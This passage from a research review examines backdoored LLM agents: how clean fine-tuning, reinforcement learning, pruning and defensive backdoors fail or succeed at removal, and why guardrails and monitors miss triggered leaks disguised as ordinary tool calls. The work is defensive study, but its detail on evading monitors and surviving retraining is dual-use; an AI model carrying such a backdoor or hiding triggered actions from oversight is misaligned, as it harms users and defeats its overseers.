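Clean training also failed to remove backdoors from agents, even when the clean data closely matched the agent's work. Wang and colleagues used half of their data for each task to plant the backdoor and a separate 30% to try to remove it. They tested the defense both with and without knowledge of which layers the attacker had altered. Across three models and two kinds of task, the attack still succeeded 90% to 100% of the time after clean training.

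On operating-system tasks, the average rose from 98.3% to 100% when the defender knew which layers the attacker had worked on, and fell from 98.3% to 96.7% when the defender didn't. On web shopping, the averages moved by one percentage point or less. These changes are too small to interpret, and knowing the layers brought no visible benefit.

In their tests of ReAgent, Li and colleagues tried general conversations instead of agent data. Their agent, built on Llama3-8B, deleted database rows when a user asked for an update.

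| Clean conversations | After 1 pass | After 2 passes | After 3 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 98% | 97% | 95% |
| 3,000 | 97% | 95% | 93% |

Attack success fell steadily with more data and more passes. But at two points per pass, the defender would need dozens more passes to remove the backdoor, and that much training on unrelated conversations might well ruin the agent's ability to operate a database first.

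Boisvert and colleagues tested whether a developer who downloads a backdoored base model can remove the backdoor by fine-tuning on clean data. For τ-bench, they planted the backdoor in the shop tasks, then trained on 70 clean airline trajectories mixed with up to 4,930 general tool-calling examples. Attack success stayed above 90%. The lack of overlap between shop and airline tasks might explain this result, but it can't explain the one on WebArena, where the defender trained on the dataset the attacker had originally poisoned, with every poisoned sample removed, and attack success stayed at 100%.

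This is partly because the poisoned web samples were copies of clean ones, with the trigger inserted and the correct action replaced by the leak. The cleaned dataset therefore teaches the agent how to act on the same kinds of page when the trigger is absent. A backdoored agent already does that, so the training reinforces its normal behaviour without contradicting the rule to leak when the trigger appears. Task success also rose at first, which a developer would probably take as a sign that the fine-tuning had worked.

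All three groups started from models trained on heavily poisoned data. Half of the data was poisoned in the experiments of Wang and colleagues, in the ReAgent tests and on τ-bench, and a quarter on WebArena. Yet the τ-bench attack needed only 100 poisoned trajectories, and these experiments don't show whether a backdoor planted with so few examples is easier to remove. On the other hand, none of the attackers had designed the backdoor to survive retraining.

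Clean training did noticeably better in one study of embodied agents, which control a vehicle or robot. In *Can We Trust Embodied Agents?*, Jiao, Xie and colleagues (2024) backdoored a language model that chooses between two motorway lanes, so that a trigger phrase in the traffic description made it choose the more dangerous one. The table shows the results of three kinds of training they tried against the backdoor.

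| Training | Attack success | Accuracy without the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Random added words during the poisoned fine-tuning | 100% | 100% |
| Further training on a small clean dataset | 58% | 100% |
| Further training on triggered inputs with correct reasoning | 0% | 100% |

The fall to 58% is the best result for clean fine-tuning on any of these agents, but a model that chose between the two lanes at random whenever the trigger appeared would still pick the wrong one about half the time. The clean training may have weakened the attacker's rule without restoring the correct one, which would leave a car unsafe. The lane-choosing model also makes one decision from one short description, which is closer to classification than to a task of 15 tool calls.

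In the last row, the defender showed the model the backdoor's trigger alongside correct reasoning, and the backdoor stopped working entirely with no loss of accuracy. Jiao and colleagues point out that this requires explicit knowledge of the trigger. Removing a backdoor by training therefore seems feasible, and the difficulty is finding inputs that make the training act on the right part of the model.

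### Rewarding the finished task

Developers often follow fine-tuning with reinforcement learning that rewards the agent for completing tasks. Unlike training the agent to copy clean trajectories, this lets it learn from its own actions, so the reward could in principle penalise malicious ones.

Boisvert and colleagues tried it on a τ-bench agent whose fine-tuning data had been 5% poisoned. They used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the agent makes several attempts at the same task and each attempt is judged against the others:

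$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s_r}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$ (1 if the attempt completed the task and 0 otherwise), and $\bar{r}$ and $s_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Training makes the actions in an attempt more likely if $A_i$ is positive and less likely if it is negative.

After three training passes over 200 shop tasks without the trigger, task success rose from 35.4% to 45.3%, but attack success only fell from 99.7% to 99.6%.

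Boisvert and colleagues explain that rewarding the outcome doesn't penalise a backdoor that lets the agent finish its task. The training tasks also contained no trigger, so the agent had no occasion to leak data and be penalised for it. Adding the trigger wouldn't have solved the problem, because an attempt that leaks a customer's record and then completes the order earns the same reward as one that completes it without leaking anything. Boisvert and colleagues suggest that such training may even strengthen the malicious behaviour, since the reward for completing the task would also reinforce the leak.

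The argument is weaker for malicious actions that prevent the agent from completing its task. The web agent that abandons its work to visit the attacker's site rarely completed a task when triggered, so a reward for completion would strongly discourage this behavior if the trigger appeared in training.

One proposal is to research process rewards, which score the intermediate steps as well as the outcome and so could penalise the leak itself. But the trigger would still have to appear during training, and whoever scored the steps would have to recognise the leak as malicious, which is the detection problem that removal was supposed to avoid.

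### Cutting weights out

A defender can also prune the model, hoping that the backdoor is in components that ordinary tasks don't need. Defenders who don't know the trigger usually use a general rule, such as removing the weights closest to zero. This rule has a poor record, and in the ReAgent tests it left most attacks working.

Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) pruned more aggressively in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*. They worked on chat models with backdoors that make the model comply with harmful requests. The backdoors were in LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights that fine-tuning adds to a model. Setting the smallest half of the adapter's weights to zero reduced attack success on Llama-3.1-8B by only 1 to 9 percentage points, and rounding the model's weights to 4-bit precision did no better overall. The smallest weights presumably contribute least to anything the model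 does, including a backdoor that fires reliably.

More selective pruning has better prospects. Bouger and colleagues cite work by Yu and colleagues (2025), who traced backdoors to particular attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text. Removing about 3% of the heads could suppress the triggered behaviour. But tracing a backdoor this precisely is much easier with triggered examples, and a defender who had those could train the model on them instead.

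A backdoor may also have no separate components to remove. In another study that Bouger and colleagues describe, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) examined backdoors that switch a model's output to another language. The heads that responded to the trigger largely overlapped with those that normally encode the output language, so removing them could damage the model's ability to write French when a user asks for it. Similarly, if an agent's backdoor used the same components as legitimate tool calls, removing them could damage the agent's ability to make those calls.

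### Installing a second backdoor

A defender who doesn't know the attacker's trigger can invent another, train the model to misbehave when it appears, and then train the model to respond to it harmlessly. If both backdoors rely on the same internal components, removing the defender's may also disable the attacker's.

This replaces $L_{\text{clean}}$ in the earlier formula with $L_d$, the loss on inputs that contain the defender's trigger $d$ and are paired with correct responses. The unknown backdoor weakens to the extent that $\nabla B_t$ and $\nabla L_d$ overlap, which they may do if the two backdoors share a mechanism. Suppose both triggers switch on one internal signal that causes the malicious action. Training on $d$ can disable both backdoors by cutting the link from the signal to the action, but if it only cuts the link from $d$ to the signal, the attacker's backdoor stays intact.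 Gradient descent will often change both links, and only experiments can show how much of the change is in the link from the signal to the action.

Before the summer of 2026, two papers proposed two-stage versions of this defence for language models: *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) and *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026). The first stage plants known triggers so that the known and unknown backdoors come to share an internal representation, and the second retrains the model to respond normally. Both papers report large reductions in attack success. Later experiments by Iwahana and colleagues and by Bouger and colleagues examine more closely when removing the known backdoor also removes the unknown one.

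#### How alike two backdoors look from inside

Iwahana and colleagues first checked whether different triggers affect a model in similar ways. For a trigger $t$ and layer $\ell$, they measured the average change in activations that the trigger causes:

$$\text{TAC}_\ell(t) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x \in D} \big[ h_\ell(x \oplus t) - h_\ell(x) \big]$$

Here $h_\ell(x)$ is the activation at the last token of prompt $x$. They then compared the directions of these changes for pairs of triggers using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones.

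The three kinds of trigger were a fixed string, a writing style such as Shakespeare's, and a sentence structure. All made the model comply with harmful requests. Two triggers of the same kind had a similarity of 0.8 to 1.0 in the middle and later layers. Pairs of different kinds, such as a string and a style, still reached 0.6 to 0.8 in the cases the researchers highlight.

This is consistent with a shared mechanism but isn't strong evidence for one. The last token comes immediately before the model's reply, so the activations there partly reflect what the model is about to write. Two backdoors that lead to similar replies would have similar activations at that token even if they worked through different mechanisms. Iwahana and colleagues acknowledge that similar outputs may account for some of the similarity. A more convincing test is to remove one backdoor and check whether the other is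 removed too.

#### Results on chat models

Their defence, which they call a dummy backdoor, needs little data. The defender first fine-tunes the suspect model on 200 harmful requests that contain the known trigger, paired with harmful replies, along with ordinary refusals so that the model doesn't become harmful in general. The defender then fine-tunes it on 200 requests with the same trigger, now paired with refusals. A developer who controls the original fine-tuning can also mix the first set into the training data and do only the removal step afterwards.

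The researchers tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. When the defender received an already backdoored model, attack success fell from 55–93% to 0–7%. When the defender controlled the training from the start, attack success ended at 0–3%. Each rate comes from 99 harmful requests, so one percentage point is about one request.

The comparison with other defences on Llama-3.1-8B shows how much knowing the trigger helps. The last column gives the range of MT-Bench scores across the three attacks. MT-Bench is a test of general helpfulness marked out of 10.

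| Defence | String | Style | Sentence structure | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 93% | 78% | 5.0–5.3 |
| Refusal training, no trigger | 58% | 88% | 24% | 5.3–5.4 |
| Pruning | 75% | 92% | 71% | 5.0–5.5 |
| 4-bit rounding | 83% | 88% | 69% | 4.8–5.1 |
| CROW | 76% | 91% | 77% | 4.9–5.3 |
| BEEAR | 8% | 59% | 16% | 1.6–4.7 |
| Defensive backdoor | 1% | 7% | 2% | 5.2–5.4 |

CROW trains the model to keep its activations consistent from layer to layer. BEEAR searches for a change to the activations that acts like a trigger, then trains the model to behave safely when that change is applied. BEEAR was the only other method to make much difference to the string attack, but it left the model close to useless, with a helpfulness score of 1.6.

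The most useful comparison is the second row, where the model was trained to refuse harmful requests without any trigger. This reduced attack success on the sentence-structure backdoor from 78% to 24%. It barely reduced attack success on the style backdoor, so the known trigger seems to matter. But part of the defence's success may come from making the model more likely to refuse. Before the defence, the Qwen model with the sentence-structure backdoor complied with 23% of harmful requests that contained no trigger, and afterwards it complied with 1%.

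The string results have another possible explanation. Before the defender installed anything, the defender's chosen trigger string already made the string-backdoored Llama model comply with 33% of harmful requests, compared with 5% without a trigger. The unknown backdoor apparently responded to odd strings in general, so the defender was partly training on an approximation of the real trigger. This explains much less of the results for the style and sentence-structure backdoors. The same string set them off only 9% and 5% of the time, respectively, and both nearly disappeared after the defence.

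Iwahana and colleagues then tested harder cases. One defensive backdoor suppressed three unknown backdoors in the same model, cutting the attack success rate of each to 4% or less. The defence also worked against a trigger split into two parts, and on a smaller model in which all the weights had been trained instead of an adapter. A second set of experiments used a backdoor that makes the model begin every reply with a fixed insult. Attack success fell from at least 96% to at most 3%, which can't be explained by the model becoming more likely to refuse.

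The defence can reduce helpfulness more than the paper suggests. The paper reports no substantial loss, and this holds for Llama and Qwen. But when the defender received a backdoored Mistral model, the defence lowered its score from about 4.6 to between 4.0 and 4.2, and to just under 4 in the insult experiments. Losing about a tenth of the score is a modest drawback when the defence removes a known threat, but a defender would have to accept that loss on every model that might have a backdoor, including the clean ones.

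The larger restriction is that the defender has to know what the backdoor does. In all the successful tests, the defensive backdoor produced the same kind of misbehaviour as the unknown one. Installing and then unlearning the insult backdoor did not reliably remove the backdoor for harmful requests. Iwahana and colleagues suggest installing several defensive backdoors that cover different behaviours, but note that this would take more computing power and might make the model less useful.

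### Unlearning one of eight backdoors

Bouger and colleagues looked more closely at which backdoors fall together. They worked with six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters that continue a text and haven't been trained to chat. Most of the models received eight backdoors at once, each set off by three unusual words:

- Two switch the language to French or German.
- Two make the text describe something positive or something negative.
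- Two write everything in capitals or everything in lower case.
- Two write a fixed sentence, either "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE".

The researchers then unlearned one backdoor at a time, by showing the model its trigger followed by ordinary text, and tested the other seven.

In Llama-3.1-8B, unlearning the German backdoor also suppressed the French one. So did unlearning either of the letter-case backdoors, and the effect ran in both directions. Unlearning can therefore transfer between different behaviours, although the failed insult test might suggest otherwise. It does not always transfer. The two fixed-sentence backdoors barely weakened when any of the other six was unlearned, while unlearning a fixed-sentence backdoor weakened some of the others. Bouger and colleagues suggest that a backdoor tied to an exact sentence may depend on a broader or more robust mechanism than one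 that changes the general character of the text.

The researchers acknowledge a weakness in the experiment. All eight triggers are strings of three rare words, so the model could have learned to ignore strings of that type. This can't be the whole explanation, because the triggers for the fixed sentences have the same form and kept working. But it could still explain some of the transfer, and the effect might not transfer to a trigger made of ordinary words.

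To explain the pattern, they compared how different rounds of unlearning change the model. For each attention head and each feed-forward block $\ell$, they measured the average distance between its activations before and after unlearning backdoor $i$, which gives a profile $\bar{d}_i^{(\ell)}$. The Cross Activation Shift Distance (CASD) between two rounds is the total difference between their profiles:

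$$\text{CASD}_{i,j} = \sum_\ell \big| \bar{d}_i^{(\ell)} - \bar{d}_j^{(\ell)} \big|$$

To predict whether unlearning the German backdoor would also affect the French one, for example, they gave the model texts containing the French trigger and compared the changes caused by unlearning each backdoor. The smaller the distance between the two sets of changes, the less often the French backdoor fired after the German one was unlearned. Across the Llama and Qwen models, the average rank correlation between distance and remaining attack success was 0.88 to 0.95. Attack success typically stayed high until the distance fell below a threshold, then dropped sharply.

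Some of this high correlation would exist whatever the mechanism, because the measurements use inputs that contain the trigger. Any training that stops the model from switching to French on those inputs will tend to leave its activations similar to those seen after French has been unlearned. Defenders also can't use the distance in practice, because calculating it requires the unknown trigger and a model from which that backdoor has already been removed.

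Because of this threshold, a defender who stops the unlearning too early could find that the known trigger no longer works while the unknown backdoor is as strong as ever. The defender can measure only the known trigger's attack success rate, which isn't a reliable guide to when to stop. Transfer also increased when a larger share of the training samples contained the known trigger, with most of the gain coming from the early increases, so including it in a generous share of samples seems sensible.

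Unlearning one backdoor can also weaken another that was planted at a different stage of training. Gaperon is a family of French and English models whose developers deliberately planted language-switching backdoors during pretraining. Bouger and colleagues added their other six backdoors later. In the 8-billion-parameter version, unlearning either language backdoor removed the other and also weakened the lower-case backdoor, which was added later. This matters for anyone who downloads a base model and can't know when an attacker might have tampered with it.

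Bouger and colleagues propose a defence along these lines, in which developers plant controlled backdoors and later remove them, but they didn't test that sequence on a model an attacker had already compromised. In most of their models, the backdoor they unlearned was planted in the same short round of training as the others affected by the unlearning, which may have made the backdoors more likely to share components. Iwahana and colleagues partly fill that gap by testing models that were already backdoored, so the defender's trigger was added after the attacker's.

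### What a defensive backdoor for an agent would need

Neither group tested agents that call tools, where guessing the malicious behaviour would probably be harder. A chat model's developer can reasonably start with compliance with harmful requests, a common aim of attacks on chat models. A backdoored agent might leak data, delete files, buy a particular brand or visit a particular site. A defensive backdoor that deletes files might have no effect on one that sends customer records to an outside server.

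A defender who correctly guesses what kind of behavior the attacker's backdoor triggers still won't know its details. For example, the data-leaking agents of Boisvert and colleagues call a specific tool with a specific address. A defender could install a backdoor that makes the same kind of call, but would have to make up the address. The closest parallel in these experiments is the pair of fixed sentences that differ only in the name. Unlearning one affected the other, but more strongly in one direction than the other. Unlearning a backdoor with a made-up address might therefore remove the attacker's backdoor or leave much of it in place, and the defender couldn't tell which by testing only the known trigger.

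## Can triggered behaviour be told apart from normal behaviour?

A developer who can't tell whether retraining removed an agent's backdoor still has to monitor what the agent does. Monitoring only helps if someone who knows neither the trigger nor the malicious action can tell a triggered run from a harmless one.

On an optimistic view, triggered behaviour must be distinguishable from normal behaviour, because a backdoor helps the attacker only if it makes the agent act differently from a clean one at some point in the run. Researchers rely on this difference when they score attacks. Boisvert and colleagues count an attack as successful when the agent sends data to the attacker's address. Zhang and Pei search the tool calls for a read of stored user data followed by a request to the attacker's server. Either rule would detect triggered behaviour almost perfectly for anyone who knew the address.

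Triggered behaviour may be hard to tell apart from normal behaviour, because a malicious tool call may differ from an ordinary one only in the recipient's address. A shop's agent might properly send a customer's record to a delivery firm, and a call sending it to a thief might look much the same. Boisvert and colleagues argue that an action alone rarely shows whether it is malicious, because that depends on the user's goal and on what has happened so far. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026), which looks for harmful trajectories in a model's internal states, also treats safety as depending on how requests, tool outputs and actions relate.

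Both answers can be right, because every triggered run can differ from normal runs in a way that a defender will miss without knowing what to look for. The disagreement is therefore about how much the defender has to know.

### Guardrail models on poisoned training data

Boisvert and colleagues first tested whether guardrail models could screen poisoned trajectories out of the training data. Each cell below gives the true positive rate, then the false positive rate.

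| Guardrail model | Direct poisoning, WebArena | Direct poisoning, τ-bench | Environment poisoning, WebArena | Environment poisoning, τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 0.1% / 0.1% | 0% / 0.9% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0.9% |
| AprielGuard | 3.2% / 0.6% | 4.3% / 6.3% | 69.3% / 0% | 9.7% / 6.5% |
| Qwen3Guard | 1.0% / 0.8% | 0% / 0.2% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0.4% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 7.5% / 9.3% | 7.8% / 51.8% | 6.6% / 6.0% | 20.8% / 50.3% |

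No model caught more than 8% of the directly poisoned data. In five of the eight tests, the model flagged harmless data more often than poisoned data.

GPT-OSS-Safeguard flagged 52% of the harmless τ-bench data because it reacts to personal information, and customers in that benchmark routinely give their addresses and card details. At that rate, it should flag about half of the poisoned trajectories by chance, yet its detection rate in the environment-poisoning test was only 7.8%. The scoring probably explains the gap. A detection counted only if the model flagged the right turn, and it often flagged a customer's card number instead of the planted instruction. Discarding every flagged trajectory would probably remove about half of the poisoned ones, along with half of the good data.

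The one real success is AprielGuard, which caught 69.3% of the environment-poisoned web samples. Those pages contain an explicit instruction addressed to AI agents, the kind of text guardrail models learn to recognise. In the directly poisoned samples, the trigger is harmless-looking text, and AprielGuard caught only 3.2% of them. The agent leaks the user's goal in both cases, so AprielGuard was apparently detecting the planted instruction rather than the leak.

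Even this success may not prevent a backdoor. Boisvert and colleagues calculate that 372 of the 1,242 poisoned web samples would remain after filtering, though the published rate implies 381. Both numbers exceed the 225 at which direct poisoning began to work, so the remaining samples would probably plant a backdoor of some strength. This conclusion is inferred from a threshold for a different trigger, not from training an agent on the filtered data. On τ-bench, the strictest model would leave 158 of 200 poisoned trajectories, and 100 had been enough for a 97% attack success rate.

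But a developer can also read the flagged samples to find poisoned ones that the screening missed. AprielGuard flagged roughly 860 of the environment-poisoned web samples with no false alarms, all from pages carrying the same planted text. Reading a few would reveal that text, and a simple search would then find the rest. Weak screening might also help with this. If 454 directly poisoned samples were mixed into 45,000 clean ones, AprielGuard's rates imply about 14 true alarms and 280 false ones. A person could read all of these in a day or two and would come across the 14 unexplained data transfers.

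Counting actions of each type might have worked even better. The web agent originally couldn't call outside services, and Boisvert and colleagues added that action for their experiments. The clean trajectories therefore presumably contain few such calls or none, so the count would have exposed the poisoned samples. It would reveal very little in a company whose agents contact outside services all day. Boisvert and colleagues chose the action with such a company in mind, but their benchmark doesn't reproduce its ordinary traffic.

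### Guardrails on the running agent

The backdoored agents also ran with one of two guardrails, LlamaFirewall or Granite Guardian, which read each observation and action and ended the task if either looked dangerous. Attack success stayed between 85% and 100%, and on τ-bench it was 100% with either guardrail. LlamaFirewall's largest effect in these main tests was on the environment-poisoned web agent, where it lowered attack success from 92% to 85%.

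The LlamaFirewall guardrail seemed to do better in one test, where it lowered attack success from 55% to 37% for a 3-billion-parameter agent with a backdoor from the shop tasks working on airline tasks. For the 7-billion-parameter agent in the same test, the rate was 98% without the guardrail and 99% with it. The drop in the smaller model is probably too large to be chance, but that model's backdoor was already unreliable on airline tasks without the guardrail.

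LlamaFirewall was set to detect prompt injection, insecure code and hidden characters, and Granite Guardian to detect jailbreaks, harm and unethical behaviour. Neither checked whether the user's request called for sending data to an outside server. Although the results are strong evidence against these filters, they are therefore weak evidence about a monitor that compares each tool call with the request.

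The monitor built by Pallakonda and colleagues makes that comparison, and it is the best evidence that triggered behaviour can be told apart from normal behaviour. With gpt-5-nano as the judge, it still caught every credential upload and its false positive rate fell from 1.73% to 0.67%, though it took about two seconds longer per call. The small classifier that screens calls first had never seen the malicious upload in training, and the legitimate calls covered thousands of different commands. However, the test used a single blatant upload that is never part of the agents' software-engineering work.

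Zhang and Pei disguised their leak much better, as a search request. They fine-tuned three models of 7 to 20 billion parameters. The backdoor fired on 94% to 99% of triggered queries, while scores on a general helpfulness test fell by less than 1%. They then added rerankers, which sort retrieved documents by relevance, and two guardrail tools, NeMo Guardrails and LLM Guard.

All three inspect search results but not the outgoing request, so they act after the user's data has already left. The percentages below therefore measure how often the attacker's reply reached the agent.

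| Attacker's reply | Reranker only | With NeMo Guardrails | With LLM Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant information only | 99.9% | 99.2% | 98.8% |
| With an open request for more user data | 66.1% | 40.3% | 27.1% |
| With the same request only hinted at | 88.6% | 86.7% | 81.2% |

The guardrails detected crude manipulation in the replies. But no monitor examined the outgoing call, so the experiment shows almost nothing about whether a monitor can spot the leak itself.

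Zhang and Pei acknowledge this and suggest defences that they did not test. An operator could inspect outgoing calls for long unreadable strings or for values taken from the agent's memory. The operator could also let search tools contact only approved servers, or forbid any single run from both reading private memory and contacting an arbitrary address. Either restriction would stop a disguised leak however ordinary it looks, but the second would also block legitimate tasks that need to do both.

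*Agent-Sentry* (2026) falls between a fixed rule and a detector. It allows only tool calls that are consistent with known legitimate runs, and it tracks where the values in each call came from. If no legitimate run passed a customer's record to an outside address, it should block a call that does. Its attack tests use tasks injected into the agent's inputs rather than learned backdoors. It depends on a set of legitimate runs that covers what honest users will ask for, and an incomplete set can lead it to block many legitimate calls.

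### A monitor that flagged nearly everything

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) designed the weight monitor in *Watch the Weights* for fine-tuned models. On the agents of Boisvert and colleagues, it caught 100% of the attacks on both τ-bench and WebArena, but it also flagged 97% of harmless τ-bench tasks and 100% of harmless WebArena tasks. Flagging every task would have given the same result on WebArena, so the perfect detection rate there doesn't show that the monitor can tell attacks from normal behaviour.

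The monitor flags an input if even one token falls outside the range of alignments seen on harmless inputs, in any of the directions it watches. If it watches $t$ directions and has seen $n-1$ harmless inputs, the chance of a false alarm on the next one satisfies approximately

$$P(\text{false alarm}) \;\lesssim\; \frac{2t}{n}.$$

If the new input comes from the same source as the others, it is equally likely to rank anywhere among the $n$ inputs in a given direction. It therefore has a $1/n$ chance of setting a new maximum in that direction and a $1/n$ chance of setting a new minimum. Adding these chances over $t$ directions gives the bound.

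At the original settings, the monitor watches 40 directions per layer in most layers, or about 1,000 in a model with 7 billion parameters. Zhong and Raghunathan calibrated it on about 45,000 chats, which bounds the false positive rate at roughly 4%, and they measured rates below 1%. Boisvert and colleagues had only 1,000 examples for τ-bench, so if they kept the same settings, the bound is 200%, which guarantees nothing. Too few examples could therefore explain part of that failure.

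The number of examples can't explain the WebArena result, because the bound with 10,000 examples is about 20% and the monitor flagged everything. The examples must have differed from the test tasks in some way the monitor could detect. They came from Go-Browse, another project's collection of web-agent runs on the same websites, so the prompts, the page format or the agent's habits may have been different. On τ-bench, Boisvert and colleagues traced the problem to a calibration set dominated by general tool-calling examples, which made ordinary airline tasks look unusual. Longer tasks may make this worse, since every extra token is another chance to fall outside a range.

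An operator could probably fix the false alarms by calibrating on harmless runs of the same agent, with the same tools and system prompt. The formula requires about 200,000 runs to guarantee a 1% false positive rate, though the chat results suggest that far fewer might be enough. The operator would have to collect new runs whenever a tool or website changed enough to alter what the model reads.

A harder problem is that an operator's own runs might include the trigger, in which case the monitor would widen its ranges to include the backdoor's behaviour. Zhong and Raghunathan suspect something similar happened in their weakest result, where the monitor flagged 67% of triggered completions. Two of the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", were common in the calibration chats. When they repeated the experiment with rarer triggers, the monitor still flagged only 70%, although the share it caught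 before the model began its reply rose from 27% to 53%. Common trigger words therefore seem to explain only part of the weak result.

It is also unknown whether the monitor would still catch the attacks if its ranges were wide enough to admit harmless airline tasks, because nearly every task in the published agent results fell outside the ranges used. A fairer test would calibrate the monitor on half of the harmless benchmark runs, then measure detection on the other half at a fixed false positive rate.

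The choice of harmless data can make other detectors look better or worse too. *Probe before You Talk* evaluated its detector, BEAT, on 100 short harmless prompts. Zhong and Raghunathan tested it against a varied set of chats that included jailbreak attempts. At a 2% false positive rate, BEAT caught between 0.3% and 32% of triggered prompts, depending on the model.

### Token probabilities and early leaks

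A backdoored model may assign unusually high probabilities to the words the attacker wants, so a detector can compare its token probabilities with those of a reference model. This signal had worked on ordinary language models, but when *BackdoorAgent* tested it on agents, the attacker's target tokens were only slightly more probable than other tokens on average, and the difference was inconsistent across tasks. The detector did modestly better than chance.

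Apart from the delayed and diluted effects mentioned earlier, the format of tool calls could make triggered behaviour harder to tell from normal behaviour. Harmless calls too follow a fixed pattern and are highly predictable, so a malicious one stands out less.

This test is weaker evidence about learned backdoors than it appears. Most of the attacks in *BackdoorAgent* reach the agent through its prompt, memory or tools, so there may have been no poisoned fine-tuning to make the model overconfident. The same experiments show that task results are a poor alternative for detecting attacks. A coding agent built on Qwen2.5-72B solved 78% of tasks normally and 76% under one memory attack, even though the attack succeeded in 88% of triggered runs.

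Backdoors sometimes fire without their trigger, which is a more promising sign. Zhang and Pei found that backdoors with one-word triggers fired on about 1% of 5,000 general queries, and those with longer triggers on 0.1% to 0.3%. At 0.3%, a developer who ran 1,000 ordinary queries in a sandbox would have about a 95% chance of seeing the backdoor fire at least once. At 0.1%, the chance would be 63%.

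Pallakonda and colleagues made such misfires more common by raising the sampling temperature, which makes a model's choices more random. At a temperature of 1.2, their smaller model made the malicious call on about 1.3% of requests without the trigger. The mix of training data mattered more. When poisoned examples outnumbered benign ones, only 7 of 27 successfully backdoored models misfired on 2% or fewer of untriggered requests, compared with 31 of 36 when they didn't. Developers can test for misfires without guessing the trigger, but they still need a way to recognise the malicious call.

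### When almost every alarm is false

The hypothetical detector in the opening section raised mostly false alarms once triggers became rare, and a better detector has the same problem. Suppose an agent carries out 10,000 runs, of which 10 contain the trigger and lead to a malicious action. A detector with a 90% true positive rate catches 9 of them. With a 5% false positive rate, it also flags about 500 of the 9,990 harmless runs, so only about one in 57 alarms is real.

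In general, if a share $p$ of runs is malicious, and the true and false positive rates are $D$ and $F$, the share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{pD}{pD + (1-p)F}.$$

For half of the alarms to be real in this example, $F$ would have to be about 0.09%, or one false alarm in 1,100 harmless runs. Even if a detector raised no false alarms, a researcher would need to test it on about 3,300 harmless runs to be 95% confident that the true false-alarm rate was below 0.09%. Boisvert and colleagues ran each of the 115 tasks in the τ-bench shop test three times, for a total of 345 runs.

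Per-call false positives also add up over a run. Pallakonda and colleagues reached a rate of 0.67%. Even at that rate, if each run has ten calls and errors are independent, the monitor in this example would raise about 650 false alarms and at most 10 correct ones.

The operator could sort the alarms by destination instead of investigating each one separately. Nine leaks from one backdoor might all go to the same unfamiliar server, while the false alarms would probably be scattered among many ordinary destinations, so sorting could bring the real ones to the top. This wouldn't help with the sneaker backdoor, whose purchases all go to a legitimate shop.

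The operator could also ask the user to confirm each suspicious call. But Pallakonda and colleagues describe how users review an agent's calls at first, then start approving them automatically as the results keep coming out right. Users who received 500 needless requests for every nine useful ones would have good reason to do the same.

### Evidence that would settle the question

A decisive experiment would use agents with learned backdoors whose ordinary work includes the same kind of call as the malicious action, such as an agent that regularly sends customer records to delivery firms. Researchers would pair each malicious call with a harmless one that uses the same tool and carries similar data, so that the two differ only in whether the user's request justified them. This would remove easy clues, such as an action that never appears in clean runs.

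The test would give one monitor only the call and another the whole run. If only the second could tell the triggered call from the normal one in each pair, then whether a call is malicious would depend on its context, and monitoring could still work by using that context. If neither could, an operator would have to restrict what the agent may do instead of trying to detect abuse. For backdoors that only bias a choice, the test would have to compare batches of runs.

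The test should include several kinds of malicious action that the monitor's designers haven't seen, and harmless runs from a different period or deployment than the calibration data. The main result should be the share of attacks caught at a false positive rate of about 0.1% per run, measured on several thousand harmless runs. The trained trajectory detectors would need the same test, since they have so far succeeded mostly against attacks that don't change the model's weights.

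An easier first step would be to run Pallakonda and colleagues' monitor on Boisvert and colleagues' τ-bench agents. Those agents handle names, addresses and payment details in nearly every task, so the monitor could not tell triggered behaviour from normal behaviour only by reacting to private data.

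## Is a backdoor that no longer fires gone?

Monitoring would matter less if a developer could remove a backdoor and be sure it was gone. Researchers usually judge a removal method by the attack success rate and report that the method worked if the rate falls to near zero.

There is a good case for this standard, because the malicious action is what does the damage. An agent that notices the trigger but carries on with the user's task harms nobody. Noticing the trigger also isn't in itself a sign of tampering. Any capable model can tell that a request is in French, so an agent whose backdoor responded to French will still recognize the language after a perfect repair.

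The opposing view is that the repair may only have cut the link between the trigger and the action. If the model still treats the trigger as a special signal, later training or a slightly different input might restore the link. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) describes current repair methods as leaving traces that an attacker can easily reactivate.

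*Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues, is the best-known warning against trusting a model because it has stopped misbehaving. It found that backdoors, such as the insecure-code one described earlier, could survive safety training by supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which testers search for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and train the model against it. Adversarial training seemed to teach some models to recognise their triggers more precisely, so they stopped misbehaving on the testers' prompts but still misbehaved on the real trigger. Because those backdoors still worked, the paper doesn't show what remains of a backdoor that has stopped responding even to its real trigger. Researchers have only recently tested that on agents.

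### Scoring recognition apart from execution

In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) measured whether an agent recognises a trigger separately from whether it acts on it. They tested Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, on AgentDyn, a benchmark in which an agent handles everyday, office and banking tasks by calling tools. Their nine triggers were of the four types listed earlier: city, IP range, language and formal tone. The seven malicious actions included deleting files, changing a password and transferring money.

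The poisoned training examples taught the agent to write a fixed phrase in its reasoning whenever it met the trigger, and then to take the malicious action. All the city triggers shared one phrase ("Magic location detected!"), all the language triggers shared another, and so on. This gives two rates:

$$\text{Rec} = P(R \mid T^+), \qquad \text{ASR} = P(S \mid T^+)$$

Here $T^+$ means that the trigger is present, $R$ that the phrase appears, and $S$ that the agent carries out the malicious action. If the agent never acts without writing the phrase first, then

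$$\text{ASR} = \text{Rec} \times P(S \mid R,\, T^+).$$

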